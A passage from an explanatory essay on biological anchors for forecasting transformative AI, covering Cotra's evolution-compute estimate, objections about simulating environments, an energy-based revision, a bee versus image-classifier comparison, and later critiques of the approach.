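- **Computation per animal.** She assumed 10⁴ FLOP per second. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

The last two give 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all nervous systems together. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would add about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms do. But there were no humans for almost all of the period, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

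She thought 10⁴¹ FLOP was probably more than developers would need. Ecology determined how many animals were alive, with no pressure to save computation. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and a designer could build less noisy ones. Her most concrete evidence was AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than she estimated evolution used in one second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

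Even so, Cotra did not lower the median. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other and suspected that she had left things out, such as the cells that came before true neurons. She called keeping the median unchanged an "easy fudge" to make up for these possible omissions.

### Does the environment count?

Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, who had also reviewed the LTFF's early grants, objected that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. That could take far more computation than simulating their brains.

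Elsewhere in her report, Cotra had argued that running the AI model would probably take more computation than running its environment. Supplying text and images takes almost none, and she understood that game-playing systems used about as much computation as the games themselves. Ahuja and Schmidt, whose 2023 review McCaslin mentored, gave figures for two of Sempere's examples. A computer that can run Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and one research system for simulating the atmosphere performs about 4 × 10¹³. Running either for a billion years would add at most 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a few trillionths of Cotra's total.

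That covers only one Minecraft world, however. The total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP if each of the 10²¹ worms needed surroundings that detailed, but the extra compute would again be negligible if only ten billion larger animals did. The objection therefore depends on which organisms need a detailed world, which is unknown.

Ahuja and Schmidt had originally planned to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, but they gave up after about 15 hours. They realized that an estimate based on a smaller, simpler Earth would rest on their guesses about what evolution could have done rather than on what it actually did.

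In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger meanderingmoose took the objection much further. Natural selection acts on DNA through whole organisms, so on this view computation in the brain has no special status over what happens in the heart or the soil. Meanderingmoose therefore proposed simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom, at one FLOP per atom per second. The post gives a total of 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt noticed that its inputs multiply to 10⁶⁰. Either number is far beyond any conceivable computer. This reasonably defines an extreme upper bound but is of very little use to a forecaster, and meanderingmoose saw little reason to think that AI developers would ever reach it.

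### Ahuja and Schmidt's estimate

After dropping their first plan, Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the evolution anchor and recorded how much each would change it. Some would raise it. Jennifer Lin pointed out that evolution searched through a much wider range of brain designs than AI researchers do, though she did not estimate the effect. Ege Erdil considered the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, and that a typical planet would need far more computation. He thought this could multiply the estimate by up to a million, or leave it unchanged if the important abilities evolved within the last ten million years. In the other direction, Marius Hobbhahn argued that evolutionary methods are so inefficient that the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%.

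Ahuja and Schmidt were most interested in another idea of Erdil's, which was to limit evolution's computation by the energy available to it. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called Landauer's limit. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, Earth's budget would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this figure for four reasons:

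- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Evolution used perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure 100 times as expensive.

That left about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency at which a human turns energy into computation. In one version they divided the energy the brain uses by the computation it performs, and in the other they used all the energy a person gets from food. They reasoned that humans must be more efficient than Earth as a whole, because about half of the Sun's energy never gets past the atmosphere. The human rate should still give an upper bound.

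The brain version gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a best guess of 9 × 10³⁷. The food version gave about 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10³⁷. They suggested that readers who accepted the method use the food version's upper bound in place of Cotra's 10⁴¹. (They give it as 1.67 × 10⁴⁰ in one place and 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ in another.) That is about a sixfold reduction, which is small compared with the uncertainty in their own results, since the food version's lower bound is about 100,000 times smaller than its upper bound.

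The upper bounds are also much lower than the method seems to imply. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy would power about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, roughly three million times the brain version's upper bound. They presumably make further reductions in their spreadsheet, perhaps for energy that living things never use, but they do not explain them in the written review. The energy budget alone does not justify lowering Cotra's figure.

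Ahuja and Schmidt had serious doubts of their own. They called the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird" and noted that published estimates for a single human brain run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. They also updated Cotra's AlphaStar comparison with GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about two seconds' worth of evolution's compute, yet GPT-4 can obviously do far more than a worm. The project took about ten hours a week for two months. When Ahuja and Schmidt posted it in March 2024, they labeled it an unpolished draft and said they were unlikely to do much more on it.

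### Bees and image classifiers

Cotra had also claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted as guicost, tested this claim with few-shot image classification, in which a learner sorts new images into categories after seeing a few examples of each. Shor chose this task partly because learning quickly from little data would matter for transformative AI, but mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it.

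The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four other pictures, each with a tube beside it. The tube by the matching picture led to sugar water. The researchers trained the bees for three days to find an exact match. They then tested the bees with new pictures, where none matched the sample exactly and the correct choice was the one in the same category. The categories were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees had never practiced matching by category, but they chose correctly about 60% of the time.

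For comparison, Shor looked for a machine learning model that worked with similarly small images and picked the least accurate one on a public list, because its score was closest to the bees'.

| | Bees | Machine learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | About 60% (equivalent to about 55% with five choices) | 72.8% |
| Accuracy by guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Image size | About 20 × 20 pixels, as the bees saw it | 32 × 32 pixels |
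| Computation per image | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10⁷ FLOP |

Shor estimated the bees' computation from the size of their brains. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion connections. Using figures for human neurons, Shor arrived at 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for the whole brain. About a third of the neurons are in the regions that handle learning and much of vision, which gives 4 × 10⁹ for those regions. Shor then assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily," that a bee takes five seconds to classify an image. Shor estimated the model's computation by scaling down a published figure for a larger network of the same type.

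On these numbers, the model used a thousandth of the bees' computation and was more accurate, although its images may have been easier to tell apart. Shor had expected the bees to be more efficient, but considered the gap small compared with the uncertainty about brains and concluded that the result broadly supported Cotra's approach. If a transformative model also needed a thousandth of a human brain's computation, the median date in Cotra's forecast would move from about 2050 to about 2035, but Shor advised readers to move it only to 2045.

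The thousandfold gap between the bee and the model disappears if a bee needs half a second to classify an image and uses 1% of the relevant brain regions to do it. Both assumptions are plausible. Shor cites one estimate that humans use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify an image.

Several readers thought the comparison was unfair to the bees. Rohin Shah, who also summarized the study for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that the model did one job, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance. A bee might also recognize the right picture but fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that the result supported a reduction of about 20 times for a transformative model instead of 1,000. Another reader objected that Shor had counted only the computation for running the trained model, although training takes most of the resources. A third noted that engineers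 can cut the computation needed to run such networks at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, which would widen the gap.

Shor agreed that the comparison favored the machine, and thought the bees' ability to learn from fewer examples was perhaps the most important thing it left out. The study is good evidence that a small artificial network can match a bee on one visual task, but much weaker evidence about how AI compares with insects in general, which was McCaslin's question.

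### What biology can tell a forecaster

The main argument for biological comparisons is that forecasters once had little else to go on. One respondent to the LessWrong question *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* recalled that for decades the brain was the only intelligent system available, so any estimate had to start with it. Even a very rough estimate can rule out some claims. If evolution produced human intelligence using 10⁴¹ FLOP and no plan, it would be odd to claim that capable engineers could never do so with the same amount of compute.

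In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credited Cotra's report with correctly predicting that AI would keep improving as developers used more computation. But he no longer found its central forecast, the 2050s, plausible. By then, most estimates fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The biology may not be the reason the forecast looks too late, because Cotra's dates also depended on how quickly hardware got cheaper, methods improved and companies increased their spending.

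A more basic problem is that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution changes genomes at random and keeps those that lead to more offspring, whether or not they produce more intelligence. Modern training calculates how to adjust every number in a network to reduce its errors, then adjusts them all at once. The total computation evolution used may therefore reflect how wasteful evolution was more than how hard intelligence is to produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued for discarding biological anchors altogether, because progress depends on new methods nobody can foresee. Carl Shulman replied that researchers tend to find better methods soon after they get more computing power, which would make computation a useful guide.

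The estimates also vary too widely to support firm conclusions. Cotra's medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Meanderingmoose calculates that her assumptions about spending, hardware and methods would make about 10¹³ times as much effective computation available after 30 years. Her lowest and highest anchors would therefore be reached roughly three decades apart, and there is no way to tell from the biology which one to use.

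Recent work suggests there may be no single ratio for comparing brains with machines. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compared the two on several measures. A person uses about 6 joules of brain energy per spoken word. Large language models on current chips use less, but only by handling many requests at once, which spreads out the energy needed to move data through memory. The brain stores an estimated 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the largest AI chip in the survey. It also needs far less energy to learn, since 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training one fairly small language model. Shor's comparison was similarly split, as the machine needed fewer resources to run but the bees learned more quickly.

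Forecasters can now also measure AI's progress directly. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. That trend could break, but forecasters can check it against each new model. They can't check Cotra's estimate in a similar way, because nobody can rerun evolution.
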